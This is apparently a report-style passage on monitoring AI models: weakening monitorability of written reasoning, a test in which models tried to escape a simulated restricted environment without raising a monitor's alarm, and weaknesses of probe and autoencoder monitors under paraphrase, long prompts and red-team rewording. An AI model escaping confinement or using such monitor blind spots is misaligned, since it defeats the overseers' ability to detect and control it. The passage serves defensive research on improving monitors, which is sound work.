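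Developers typically monitor an AI model by having another model review its actions and written reasoning. The need for other forms of monitoring has grown. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor were weakening. In the technical report behind this assessment, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

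*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. In another test, AISI asked models to break out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and it refused to try in 64% of the trials. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

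These tests concern monitors that read actions or text. They strengthen the case for reading internal features, because a model that solves a problem without writing down its reasoning must still compute the solution internally. But they don't show that feature-level monitors would have caught the escapes. *Rogue AI agents* reports that signs of risky actions can appear inside a model before it acts, but leaves open whether monitoring for those signs would catch failures that current monitors miss. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

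### How well the remedies work

The simplest remedy is to measure performance separately on each type of input, which has already exposed faults. A test made up mostly of short prompts would hide the averaging probe's failure on long ones. Comparing monitors at the same rate of false alarms, as Mishra and colleagues did, also prevents a monitor from looking better just because it flags more. The results could go in a record like the one for a label with a stated range, listing the share of requests missed after paraphrasing, in long prompts and under deliberate attack. The operator can use these results to decide where to add another check, although measurement does not make the monitor itself more reliable.

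Training can remove weaknesses that developers have already found. Kramár and colleagues trained one type of probe only on short prompts, and it missed 87.9% of harmful requests in long ones. Adding long prompts to its training cut this to 1.3%, but training cost 22 times as much. Their selected probe, which used a better way of combining token scores, missed 3.0% without any long prompts in training. The gains did not extend far beyond long prompts. Even with long prompts in its training, the first probe still missed 29% of harmful conversations of several turns and 36% of the requests rewritten by the red team. The group says its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to a defence. Huang and colleagues penalised latents that disappear under paraphrase, but this also made the latents more active on unrelated texts.

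Mathematical guarantees could in principle cover every input within a limit, including those that no search has found. So far these guarantees are weak for autoencoder features. Ladner and Althoff could certify only a few of the most active latents, and they worked one layer at a time because their methods cannot yet handle a whole language model. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* also warns that an autoencoder whose active features never changed would pass any stability test but reveal nothing about the model.

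A guarantee is easier to calculate for a linear readout, such as a single linear probe. It is hard to find out how far a rewording can move the activations, and a sentence with the same meaning might move them much further than the guarantee covers.

Combining a monitor with another kind of evidence has given the best practical results so far. Kramár and colleagues used the probe alone for the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of all cases, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Together they made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost, although the uncertainty in the error rates was large. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier detected partly different signals, so the two together could resist attacks better than either alone.

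The benefit of combining the two checks depends on how often they miss different requests. On the requests the red team rewrote, the selected probe missed 42.5% and Flash missed 20.7%. If either check could flag a request and their misses were independent, the combination would miss about 8.8% (0.425 × 0.207). If the probe also missed every request that Flash missed, the combination would still miss 20.7%.

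Using the probe to choose which requests get the second check saves money but gives up some of this protection, because a harmful request with a very low probe score never reaches that check. The first stage can use a low threshold, since a false alarm there leads only to a closer look, not a refusal. An earlier two-stage system built by Cunningham and colleagues sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. An operator could also send a random sample of the low-scoring requests to the second check to estimate how many harmful ones the probe misses.
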